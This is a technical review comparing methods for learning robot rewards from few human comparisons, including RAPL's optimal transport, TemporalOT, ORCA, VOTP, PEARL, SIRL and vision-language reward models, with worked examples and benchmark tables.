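In a 100-frame video, each frame carries a weight of 0.01. Cosine distance can't exceed 2, so two bad frames add at most $2 \times 0.01 \times 2 = 0.04$ to the transport cost through their own matches. Under exact transport, the whole effect of changing those two frames has the same limit, because keeping the old plan would raise the cost by at most 0.04 and the new optimal plan can't have a higher cost than the old one.

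This matters most for safety preferences, where a moment's contact with a person or a hot surface can outweigh everything else in the video. An attempt that follows a slightly different but harmless path might differ from the preferred video by 0.05 in every frame, giving it a transport cost of about 0.05. An otherwise perfect attempt with two dangerous frames would have a lower transport cost.

Training the encoder can't remove the limit. Suppose a user ranks two almost identical videos, and the worse one contains two frames of dangerous contact. Even if the encoder separates those frames as far as cosine distance allows, the videos' distances to the anchor differ by at most 0.04, and the model assigns the user's answer a probability of only 0.51. An irrelevant cue that lasts the whole video, such as the lighting, can make the distances differ by up to 2. Training on rankings about brief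 events therefore strongly favors the wrong feature if one is available.

RAPL's published tasks mostly involve faults that last a while. A finger inside a cup stays there while the robot carries the cup, and a squeezed bag stays squeezed. In the avoiding task, pushing an object across the forbidden area probably takes up a good part of the video, so this task is unlikely to test brief events either.

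Transport doesn't require equal weights. Raising the weight of each dangerous frame from 0.01 to 0.1 would raise the limit from 0.04 to 0.4, but a person or program would have to recognise the danger first. At that point it may be simpler to penalise the danger directly. Fu and colleagues suggest a separate safety reward for the related problem of demonstrations that contain dangerous behaviour.

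### Context windows and time bands

Fu and colleagues put two repairs for order into a method called TemporalOT. The first compares short runs of frames instead of single frames. With a context length of $k$, the ground cost becomes

$$\hat{C}_{ij} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{h=0}^{k-1} c(x_{i+h}, y_{j+h})$$

Suppose the demonstration shows states A, A, B and the robot visits A, B, A, with a ground cost of 1 between A and B. With a context length of 2, and the last frame repeated where a window runs past the end, the demonstration's windows are AA, AB and BB, and the robot's are AB, BA and AA. Two pairs match exactly, and matching BA with BB costs 0.5, so the transport cost, averaged over the three pairs, is now 0.17 instead of zero.

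Windows detect changes in local order much better than changes in the order of whole stages. With a context length of 3, swapping the two halves of a 100-frame video alters only the four windows at the ends of the halves. Under cosine distance, this adds at most 0.04 to the transport distance, the same amount as two bad frames. Cleaning the gripper after handling the food instead of before would still add very little.

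The second repair is a time band, which allows robot frame $i$ to match preferred frame $j$ only if $|i - j|$ is at most some width. The band does enforce the order of stages, up to its width. The printed objective multiplies the cost of matches outside the band by zero, but the derived solution correctly forbids these matches.

Fu and colleagues tested TemporalOT on nine simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with two demonstrations per task. An attempt counted as a success only if the task was complete at the last step. TemporalOT succeeded in 61.1% of attempts on average, compared with 35.5% for ordinary transport with the same discount factor of 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.99, ordinary transport averaged 27.8%. Lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.9 raised its success rate on the basketball task from 0% to 76.6%, so some of transport's poor results come from the learning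 settings.

The band relies on the robot and the demonstrator moving at similar speeds. To test this, Fu and colleagues sped up the basketball demonstration by dropping frames. Success fell from 94.4% at the original speed to 91.8% at double speed, 77.2% at triple and 43.8% at quadruple. Some of the fall may have happened because the missing frames showed important moments. The band's width also needs tuning, because a narrow band gives the robot too little information to learn from and a wide one amounts to ordinary transport. Centring the band on the best-matching earlier frame of the demonstration worked slightly better than centring it on the frame at the same time step.

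### Ground costs that look ahead

Another repair adds the near future to the comparison. Zhu and colleagues describe a method called AILOT that compares two states as they are now and again $k$ steps later, in an embedding trained to reflect where the agent is heading. If $\varphi$ is that embedding, $s$ the robot's states and $e$ the expert's, the ground cost is

$$C_{ij} = \lVert \varphi(s_i) - \varphi(e_j) \rVert^2 + \lVert \varphi(s_{i+k}) - \varphi(e_{j+k}) \rVert^2$$

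Matching pairs of consecutive states instead of single states is a simple way to distinguish a half-open drawer that is opening from one that is closing.

Both versions show the direction of movement but give little information about which of two distant stages came first. The result also depends on speed, since a fast robot gets further in $k$ steps than a slow one. AILOT also needs an additional embedding, which would have to be trained on either RAPL's rankings or a proxy task.

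### Demonstrations with the wrong timing

People's videos contain pauses and rushed parts, so a method that tolerates differences in speed but still preserves order would be more useful for them. Dynamic time warping, an older technique from speech recognition, looks like a natural candidate. It matches the first frame of one video to the first frame of the other, and last to last, and never goes backwards in between. Any number of robot frames may match the same frame of the preferred video.

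Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, use small grid worlds to show how ordinary transport, dynamic time warping and TemporalOT each fail. They propose a different reward, ORCA (ORdered Coverage Alignment), which estimates how well the robot has visited every frame of the demonstration in order. The closeness of robot frame $t$ to demonstration frame $j$ is

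$$p_{t,j} = e^{-\lambda c(x_t, y_j)}$$

with $\lambda$ a scaling constant. Coverage up to demonstration frame $j$ then follows from

$$V_{t,j} = \max\{V_{t-1,j},\ V_{t,j-1}\, p_{t,j}\}$$

The first term keeps the best coverage reached so far. The second multiplies the coverage of the earlier frames by the current closeness to frame $j$, so reaching a late stage earns little if the robot skipped an earlier one. The reward at time $t$ is $V_{t,m-1}\, p_{t,m}$, where $m$ is the last demonstration frame. This reward stays high only while the robot remains in the final state.

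A one-dimensional example reproduces the failures. The demonstration's three frames are at positions 0, 1 and 5, so it moves faster at the end, while the robot can move only one unit per frame. In the band column, the robot's first two frames must match the demonstration's first frame, the next two must match its second, and the last two must match its third. ORCA uses $\lambda = 1$.

| Robot's frames | Transport cost | Cost with a band | Time-warping cost | ORCA's total reward |
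|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (finishes) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 4 | 1.57 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 (runs backwards) | 0.83 | 3.50 | 16 | 0.01 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (stalls) | 1.50 | 1.50 | 4 | 0.09 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 (too slow) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 3 | 0.23 |

Ordinary transport can't distinguish the robot that finishes from the one that runs backwards. The band separates those two but scores the slow robot as highly as the one that finishes. Dynamic time warping has no column constraint, so a stalled robot can match almost all its frames with the demonstration frame at 1, and only the last frame adds to its distance. Only ORCA ranks the robot that finishes above the others.

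Huey and colleagues ran their main experiments on ten Meta-World tasks with one demonstration each. To create bad timing, they kept the first fifth of each demonstration at its original speed and sped up the rest five to ten times. The score measures how much of the episode the robot spends in a successful state, relative to the expert, so finishing early also raises the score.

| Reward | Mistimed demonstration | Well-timed demonstration |
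|---|---|---|
| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Ordinary transport | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Counting stages passed | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| ORCA alone | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| ORCA after training on TemporalOT | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Huey and colleagues credit the ordinary transport baseline to Tian and colleagues, but it isn't RAPL. Every method in this table used the same frozen ResNet-50, an image network not trained on human preferences, so the comparison tests rules for matching frames, not RAPL's encoder. A better encoder might have raised all the scores, since the robots often copied the arm's general motion but missed details such as lining up the gripper with the object.

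The transport baseline's low score of 0.04 may also partly reflect an unsuitable setting. Huey and colleagues report an entropy weight of 1 on these tasks. Unless the code rescales the costs, that is large enough compared with typical cosine distances to make the transport plan almost uniform. The failure with reversed videos doesn't depend on this setting.

When trained with ORCA alone on a task that requires picking up a stick and pushing a bottle with it, the robot pushed the bottle without the stick. The arm starts near the stick, which gives it partial credit for the earlier stages. Training with TemporalOT before switching to ORCA raised the score on the well-timed version of the task from 0.00 to 0.48. But this first phase can hurt when TemporalOT fails. On four tasks with a simulated humanoid, ORCA averaged about 63 successful steps without it and 43 with it. And if the demonstration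 contains a stage the robot physically can't reach, missing that stage lowers every later reward.

ORCA handles safety preferences worse than optimal transport does. Its coverage never decreases, so a harmful detour is penalized only for the time it takes. In the example, inserting a frame at −10 between 1 and 2 raises the transport cost of the robot that finishes from 0.83 to 2.05, while ORCA's total reward stays at 1.57.

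### Matching only part of a video

Sometimes the preferred video contains material that the robot shouldn't copy, such as a long pause, or it leaves out part of the task. Zhu and colleagues describe two forms of transport for examples that are incomplete or contaminated. Partial transport moves only a fixed share $m$ of the weight and picks the cheapest part to match. Unbalanced transport lets the row and column totals deviate from their targets, at a price:

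$$\min_{P \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} C_{ij} P_{ij} + \lambda_1 D(\text{row totals}) + \lambda_2 D(\text{column totals})$$

Here $D$ is a version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence that measures how far the totals are from the original weights. When $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are very large, the problem reduces to ordinary transport.

In the example with the hesitant demonstrator, partial transport with $m = 0.6$ gives the prompt robot a cost of zero, because it can match one frame each at 0, 1 and 2. The robot that never moves gets zero too, because three of its frames match the demonstrator's three at 0. Partial transport also ignores 40% of the robot's own frames, which could include every dangerous one.

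Unbalanced transport can treat the two videos differently. A large $\lambda_1$ forces it to match nearly all the robot's frames, while a smaller $\lambda_2$ lets it leave some of the preferred video's frames unmatched. This keeps the penalty for unusual robot frames but weakens the requirement to complete every stage. The method also requires choosing $\lambda_2$, and the right value depends on how much of the preferred video is irrelevant, which varies between videos.

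### Simpler rewards without a transport plan

If $\lambda_2$ falls to zero and the row constraint stays strict, every robot frame simply goes to its nearest preferred frame. This is one of the two simpler rewards that Dong, Omori and Ross (2026), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, compare with transport. They call it Min-Dist:

$$r_i = -\min_j c(x_i, y_j)$$

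The other reward, Seg-Match, divides the demonstration into as many consecutive segments as the robot's video has frames. It compares each robot frame only with the closest frame in the corresponding segment. When both videos have the same length, it compares frames at the same moment. Neither reward requires solving an optimisation problem.

Dong and colleagues first tested these rewards on recorded data, where the algorithm learns from existing episodes and can't practise. They used 23 datasets from the D4RL benchmark, covering simulated walking, hand manipulation and maze navigation, with one demonstration per dataset. D4RL scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The team also tested the rewards on nine Meta-World tasks, where the robot learns through practice, with two demonstrations per task. The table gives averages calculated from their published totals.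 IQL and ReBRAC are algorithms for learning from recorded data.

| Reward | Recorded data, IQL (23 datasets) | Recorded data, tuned ReBRAC (9 walking datasets) | Practice, success rate (9 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transport | 51.5 | 83.6 | 43.5% |
| TemporalOT | 53.0 | 84.3 | 50.0% |
| Seg-Match | 53.3 | 84.3 | 45.9% |
| Seg-Match, smoothed over time | – | – | 48.8% |
| Min-Dist | 52.7 | 84.2 | 0% |
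| True reward | 54.2 | 88.5 | 20.8% |

On recorded data, the choice of reward makes little difference. Even Min-Dist does about as well as transport, perhaps because these learning algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour and the data contain few episodes of a robot sitting still. Walking also repeats the same positions, so their order matters less. But with TD3+BC, an older and weaker algorithm, both transport rewards did better than both simple ones on the walking datasets.

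The result changes completely when the robot can practise. Min-Dist never succeeds, because a robot that stays near any state in the demonstration, including the first one, gets almost the maximum reward. (The true reward also does poorly here because it is zero until the robot finishes the task, which rarely happens by chance.)

In Dong and colleagues' table, ordinary transport succeeds 43.5% of the time without any information about order, which somewhat weakens their conclusion that some constraint on timing is essential for learning through practice. Ordinary transport differs from Min-Dist in its column constraint, which requires the robot to visit every part of the demonstration. Respecting order adds another 2 to 6 percentage points. About three quarters of TemporalOT's lead over ordinary transport comes from two tasks on which the transport results varied widely between runs.

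The benefit of a time band is therefore uncertain. TemporalOT beat ordinary transport by 26 points in Fu and colleagues' experiments and by 6 in Dong and colleagues' experiments, which used the same nine tasks but mostly different demonstrations. Huey and colleagues found it slightly worse than ordinary transport when demonstrations were well timed, but they gave all their matching methods context windows, which may already have provided most of the benefit.

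Adding demonstrations can worsen the problem of ignoring order. On recorded data, Dong and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from one to 20 and scored each episode against the one that gave it the highest total reward. Scores for ordinary transport and Min-Dist declined, while those for TemporalOT and Seg-Match held up. RAPL uses the same selection rule with ten expert videos in simulation, but its policies learn through practice, so the same decline may not occur.

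### Whether RAPL needs transport

These results suggest that RAPL could probably replace transport in its reward with a comparison of frames at the same moment, provided the robot and the preferred videos move at similar speeds. The two methods often agree because, if both videos have the same number of frames and move steadily forward along a single scale of progress, the optimal transport plan already matches the first frame with the first, the second with the second and so on. They differ when a robot goes backwards, which the simpler method correctly penalises.

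The simpler comparison is also faster, because its computing time grows in proportion to the video's length rather than the square of that length. With 20 demonstrations, Dong and colleagues needed 48 minutes to compute transport rewards for one maze dataset and then 20 minutes to train the policy. Computing transport rewards is less of a burden for RAPL, which uses short videos and ten examples.

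Replacing transport in the encoder's training is a bigger step that none of these experiments tests. With a same-moment distance, the encoder could learn from rankings about order, since a video and its reordering would no longer be equally far from everything else. But people rank good and bad attempts together, and these probably differ more in pace than expert demonstrations do. If one robot pauses for a second before an otherwise perfect attempt, the distance compares every later frame with the wrong moment in another good attempt. To keep the two videos close, the encoder might then learn to ignore progress. Transport penalises the pause too, but it can still match the remaining frames with the right stages. Dong and colleagues didn't train or compare encoders, and they name representation learning as the next thing to study.

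## Other ways to get a reward from few human comparisons

RAPL uses a person's rankings to tune an image encoder for one task. Several other methods use just as few labels in different ways. VOTP (Video-based Optimal Transport Preference; Luu et al., ICML 2026) does not change the encoder and copies about ten labels to thousands of unlabelled clips. *PEARL* (Liu, Du et al., 2023) reuses labels from an earlier task. In SIRL (Bobu et al.), people judge which behaviours are alike instead of which is better. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) trains one large reward model in advance, so a new user only has to write an instruction.

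| Method | The person supplies | Trained part | Frozen part | Role of transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 20 to 150 rankings of three videos, plus preferred videos | Last layer of an image encoder | Rest of the image network | Matches the frames of two videos |
| VOTP | About 10 choices between two clips | Direct reward model | Video model | Matches labelled clips to unlabelled ones |
| PEARL | Choices between clips of an earlier task | Direct reward model | None | Matches clips of one task to clips of another |
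| SIRL | Hundreds of similarity answers, then choices between two behaviours | Encoder, then a reward network | Encoder, in the second stage | None |
| Robometer | A written instruction | Vision-language model, in advance | Whole model, in ordinary use | None |

### Spreading ten labels over thousands of clips

In VOTP, a person picks the better clip from each of about ten pairs of short clips. S3D, a frozen video model trained on clips of everyday human activities, turns each whole clip into one embedding. VOTP then uses optimal transport to match all the labelled clips to two unlabelled clips, X and Y. If it matches the winning clips to X and the losing clips to Y, X is probably better.

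Suppose there are $K$ labelled pairs, and in each the person preferred clip $g$ to clip $b$. With $P$ as the transport plan, the score is

$$S(X,Y) = 4K \sum_{(g,b)} \big(P_{gX}P_{bY} - P_{gY}P_{bX}\big)$$

The first product is large when X matches the winner and Y the loser, and the second is large when X matches the loser and Y the winner. The factor $4K$ keeps the score between −1 and 1. A positive score means X is better (the published formula has the opposite sign).

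In this example, a person labelled two pairs of clips, preferring A to B and C to D. Each labelled clip has a weight of 0.25, and X and Y have a weight of 0.5 each.

| Labelled clip | Weight sent to X | Weight sent to Y |
|---|---|---|
| A, drawer fully open | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| B, gripper misses the handle | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| C, drawer half open | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| D, gripper pushes the drawer shut | 0.10 | 0.15 |

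The pair A and B contributes $0.20 \times 0.20 - 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0375$. The pair C and D contributes $0.15 \times 0.15 - 0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.0125$. Multiplying their sum, 0.05, by 8 gives a score of 0.4 in favour of X. VOTP keeps a label only if its score exceeds a threshold, which Luu and colleagues set between 0.15 and 0.45 in simulation and at 0.6 on a real robot. The real-robot version would therefore discard this label. VOTP then trains an ordinary direct reward model on the labels it keeps.

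In the published settings, the score mostly doesn't depend on which clips were compared with each other. VOTP handles one unlabelled pair at a time, so X and Y must each receive half the weight. If every labelled clip appears in one comparison, the score is then the share of the winners' weight that goes to X minus the share of the losers' weight that goes to X. In the example, this is 70% minus 30%, or 0.4. The score would be the same if the person had preferred A to D and C to B.

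This means VOTP can fail to choose between two clips even when a person would find the choice easy. Suppose there are two labelled pairs, one comparing an excellent attempt with a good one and the other comparing a poor attempt with a terrible one. If clip X resembles the two best attempts and clip Y the two worst, X is matched with one winner and one loser, and the score is zero. This matters less with ten randomly drawn pairs, because the winners are usually better than the losers overall, but a user who only compared close attempts would give VOTP little useful information.

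### What VOTP achieved with ten labels

Luu and colleagues tested VOTP on four datasets of simulated walking and four Meta-World manipulation tasks. Each dataset or task had 10 labelled pairs, plus 10,000 unlabelled pairs for walking or 50,000 for manipulation. All the policies learned from recorded data. The table gives averages of the published task scores. LiRE, the strongest competitor on manipulation, builds a ranked list from the same number of labels.

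| Reward used in training | Walking (score) | Manipulation (success) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 50 | 51% |
| Direct reward model, 10 labels | 65 | 31% |
| LiRE, 10 labels | 85 | 64% |
| VOTP, 10 labels | 93 | 68% |
| Direct reward model, true labels for every pair | 92 | 73% |
| True reward | 94 | 71% |

The paper reports an average of 80.1% for true labels on manipulation, but the four task scores average 73%, so VOTP comes closer to the result with true labels than the reported average suggests.

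The policy in the top row learns from recorded data with no reward information, and it still succeeds about half the time because it stays near behaviour that often worked. On manipulation, using only ten labels gave worse results than using none. VOTP closed most of the gap between using no reward and using the true reward, though its lead over LiRE on manipulation is small compared with the variation between runs. Without the extra labels, the direct reward model needed roughly 50 to 100 comparisons on walking and about 1,000 on manipulation to match the true reward.

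Between 90% and 99% of the inferred labels agreed with the true reward on six of the seven datasets checked. On the seventh, sweeping a puck into a hole, only 67% agreed, but the policy still succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 59% for one trained on true labels. Labels from real people, including four participants from outside robotics, lowered the average over seven datasets from 78.6 to 75.5, mostly because of one walking dataset.

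To test the effect of visual distractions, the team changed the lighting, textures or background of the unlabelled clips but not the labelled ones. Average success on two tasks stayed between 74% and 82%, compared with 78% without changes. The reward model and the policy used the simulator's numbers as input, not the altered images, so the test only measures whether labels still spread correctly to the unlabelled clips. The distractions were also unrelated to which clip was better. A trait that predicts the preferences and then changes, like the cube colours in Hwang and colleagues' experiments, would be a harder test.

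The team tested VOTP and a direct reward model on a real Sawyer arm, giving both the same five labels for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. VOTP lifted the banana in 8 of 10 attempts and opened the drawer in 7 of 10, while the direct reward model succeeded in 5 of 10 on each task. Over both tasks, VOTP's success rate was 25 percentage points higher, a difference of about 1.7 standard errors. The robot results agree with the simulations but aren't enough to establish the advantage on their own.

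### Whether the encoder needs tuning on preferences

VOTP shows that a reward can reflect human choices without anyone tuning the encoder on them. In the RAPL experiments, transport rewards built on untuned encoders mostly failed, but the two methods use the encoder differently. RAPL's frozen embeddings directly set the reward for every frame, and the reward only has good examples to compare with. VOTP uses its embeddings once, to decide which of two clips looks more like the winners, and it also has losing clips to compare with. A separate reward model then learns from thousands of these inferred labels and can average out many of the mistakes in them.

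The encoders also differ. S3D encodes a whole clip, so reordering the frames can change its embedding but not RAPL's distance. When Luu and colleagues replaced S3D with the image encoders R3M and CLIP, performance generally fell, most clearly on a walking dataset and on opening a door.

The larger reservation is that VOTP's benchmark only tests preferences for the clip that gets further with walking or a standard manipulation task. A video model trained on human activity probably represents an opening door quite well, but it may not represent the gap between two objects on their way to a goal. Suppose that pushing the objects together rather than separately changes the squared distance between two clips by 1, while the objects' starting positions change it by up to 20. VOTP would then mostly match clips with similar starting positions, and the inferred labels would carry little information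 about what the user wants. Tuning the encoder on preferences could shrink the irrelevant differences. Running VOTP on RAPL's grouping tasks, with and without a tuned encoder, would test this, but neither research group has done so.

VOTP's policies also learned only from recorded behaviour, without trial and error. A learning algorithm that stays close to recorded behaviour has few chances to exploit a faulty reward, so these results don't show that VOTP's reward model would work in the kind of training where the direct reward model failed on RAPL's simulated arm.

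### Moving preferences from one task to another

PEARL goes further and asks for no labels on the new task. It matches clips of an earlier, labelled task to clips of the new one, then copies the preferences across. An ordinary ground cost can't do this, because the distance between a video of pressing a button and one of opening a window means very little. Liu and colleagues use the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which only ever compares distances within a task:

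$$\min_P \sum_{i,i',j,j'} \big|d_s(x_i, x_{i'}) - d_t(y_j, y_{j'})\big|^2\, P_{ij}\, P_{i'j'}$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_{i'}$ are clips of the old task, $y_j$ and $y_{j'}$ are clips of the new one, and $d_s$ and $d_t$ measure distance within each task. The plan is good if it matches clips that are far apart in the old task to clips that are far apart in the new one.

Suppose the old task has a good, a middling and a bad clip. The middling clip is 1 unit from the good one and 3 from the bad one, and the good and bad clips are 4 apart. If three clips of the new task have the same distances between them, only one matching preserves those distances, and it shows which new clip is good. If the distances in both tasks were 2, 2 and 4, a matching that swapped the good and bad clips would fit as well as the correct one, but it would reverse the preference between them. PEARL therefore relies on good and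 bad attempts being arranged differently, for instance with successes closer together than failures.

In tests on ten pairs of simulated tasks, an average of 75% of the copied labels were correct, with a range of 63% to 87%. Liu and colleagues expected errors, so their reward model predicts a mean and a variance for each reward, which reduces the effect of any single wrong label. Policies trained this way succeeded in 78% of attempts, compared with 71% with a standard reward model trained on the same copied labels and 84% with one trained on true labels.

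Both tasks must use the same action space, and the method becomes slow with high-dimensional input, so the experiments used numerical states instead of images. Liu and colleagues suggest aligning learned embeddings to get around this. All the labels came from the tasks' own rewards, which share the goal of completing the task. Matching distances can't transfer a preference that has no counterpart in the other task, such as a wish to keep two objects together when the other task is pressing a button.

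### Asking which behaviours are alike

An encoder tuned on value rankings can drop a feature that a later preference depends on, as with the laptop beside the cup. SIRL tries to avoid this by collecting the representation before the preferences. With $A$ and $B$ as the two behaviours that a person judges most alike out of three, and $N$ as the odd one out, training lowers

$$\max\big(d(A,B) - d(A,N) + \alpha,\ 0\big) + \max\big(d(B,A) - d(B,N) + \alpha,\ 0\big)$$

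where $d$ is the squared straight-line distance between the embeddings of whole behaviours. The loss reaches zero once the chosen pair is closer together than either is to the third behaviour, by a margin of $\alpha$. The encoder then stays fixed, and each user's choices between pairs of behaviours train a small reward network on top of it.

Bobu and colleagues tested SIRL on a grid world and on a simulated Jaco arm with a laptop and a person nearby. The arm task depended on four features, including the arm's height above the table and its distance from the laptop. With 1,000 simulated answers, SIRL's embedding predicted those features better than embeddings trained on the same number of preference choices, and the rewards learned from it for 20 new simulated users were more accurate. With only 100 answers, it did no better on the arm than guessing.

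Their most relevant finding for RAPL is that the alternative encoders, which were trained on preferences, were often a worse starting point for new rewards than a network with random weights. This suggests that learning one set of values can remove or distort information needed to learn another. The comparison with RAPL isn't exact, since those encoders came from direct reward models and had no transport distance, but the result supports the concern that a RAPL encoder may work only for the user and task it was trained for.

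Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions about an arm with two relevant features. The shared encoder had about half the feature-prediction error of a random network. Rewards built on it were also more accurate, including for people whose similarity answers were left out of training, though the effect was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants struggled when both features changed at once. For example, one path might be high and near the laptop, a second high and far away, and a third low and near. To decide whether the second or third is more like the first, a person has to weigh height against distance, so similarity answers can partly reflect preferences.

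SIRL's inputs were positions and angles, 2,037 numbers per behaviour on the arm. Video contains far more data and would probably require more answers, when 1,000 were already a lot to ask for. Some participants also found that the camera angle changed which paths looked alike. One could train only the last layer of an image network on similarity answers and freeze the rest, which would be RAPL's training step with similarity questions instead of preference questions. That would make the number of answers more manageable, but the embedding would lack any information missing from the frozen features. Neither SIRL nor RAPL tries this.

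### Reward models that need no comparisons from the user

The largest change since RAPL is reward models that work across many tasks and robots. They are built on vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained one on 45,072 scored episodes to grade videos of robots from 1 to 5. Robometer, trained on more than a million videos of 21 kinds of robot, gives a reward for every frame.

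RoboReward and Robometer both judge task success well enough to train real robots. In RoboReward's tests, a starting policy moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 5% of attempts and opened a drawer in 10%. Training on the model's scores raised these rates to 50% and 80%, while training on a person's verdicts raised them to 75% and 90%. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, training on Robometer raised success on one task from 20% to 85%, while training on RoboReward raised it to 55%. They report that RoboReward often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a similar error. A robot told to put an onion in a pot put an egg there instead, and two versions of RoboReward gave it a 4 and a 5.

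Much less evidence concerns what a particular user likes. RoboReward's scale grades how fully the final state meets the instruction. A robot that delivers two objects one at a time leaves the same final state as one that pushes them together, so both should get the same grade even if the user prefers one way.

Robometer does train on preferences, but a program creates the labels, and the preferred video is simply the one that better completes the task. The program ranks a demonstration above a failure, a video of the requested task above one of another task, and a video running forwards above one with a stretch played in reverse. Adding these comparisons to progress prediction raised Kendall's tau for ordering failed, suboptimal and successful attempts from 0.31 to 0.54. Adding failed attempts to the training data raised it to 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the better version of RoboReward.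 These results don't show whether Robometer can predict which of two successful attempts a given person would choose.

Tian and colleagues found that three other general models performed close to chance on tool-use tasks. They attribute the errors of one, GVL, to general scoring criteria that it learned in pre-training and that were not calibrated to the user. Other work builds in such criteria deliberately. *R2S-Eval* (2026) replaces human judges with a vision-language model that describes smoothness, progress and visible contact for every user.

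A user can try to describe the preference in words. In *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion* (2026), a vision-language model receives pictures of several possible paths and rates each out of 100 for how well it fits an instruction about staying near or away from objects. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a simulated benchmark of preferences that people can state in language, found that current robot policies struggled to follow these preferences without further training, but could learn them with it. Rankings are most useful for preferences that a user recognises but can't describe, which the benchmark doesn't cover.

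A vision-language model can also answer the comparison questions. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) reports that on four Meta-World tasks, at least 80% of the models' choices favoured the second image. Asking each question twice with the images swapped would expose such a bias, and one could discard the answers that change. *DAPPER* (2025) reports that these models also tend to be overconfident in their choices. Even unbiased answers would reflect the model's standard for good behaviour unless the question describes the user's.

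A general model can also learn from new examples. Fine-tuning Robometer on a dataset of about 11,000 successes and failures raised its ranking score on that dataset from 0.44 to about 0.80. It is still an open question whether 20 rankings from one user would move its scores in the right direction. If they did, much of the reason for training a separate encoder for each task would disappear.

### When each method is the better choice

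The papers that introduced these five methods don't compare them with each other, so the choice depends on what a user has available and what the preference is about.

RAPL suits preferences about how a robot does one task, when the difference is visible in single frames and lasts a while. It needs some videos of the task done well, but not a large store of recorded behaviour if the robot can practise in a simulator.

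VOTP is more attractive when thousands of recorded clips already exist and the user will answer only about ten questions. Its accuracy depends on whether the frozen video model tells apart the clips the user would tell apart, so one should check a few dozen inferred labels by hand before relying on it. PEARL makes sense only if someone has already labelled a related task with the same actions and the preference is the same in both tasks. Collecting a few labels on the new task would show whether the transferred labels can be trusted.

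Answering SIRL's questions is a lot of work for a single user with a single task. The work becomes reasonable when many people will teach the same robot different tasks, because they can all share the encoder. For image input, this is still a proposal.

If the user mainly wants the robot to complete the task, a general reward model is the natural starting point because it needs no comparisons. It could also help RAPL when good videos are scarce, by picking out the attempts that complete the task. The user could then use 20 rankings to compare how the robot completed it. Some failures would have to stay in the set, or the encoder would not learn to tell them from successes.
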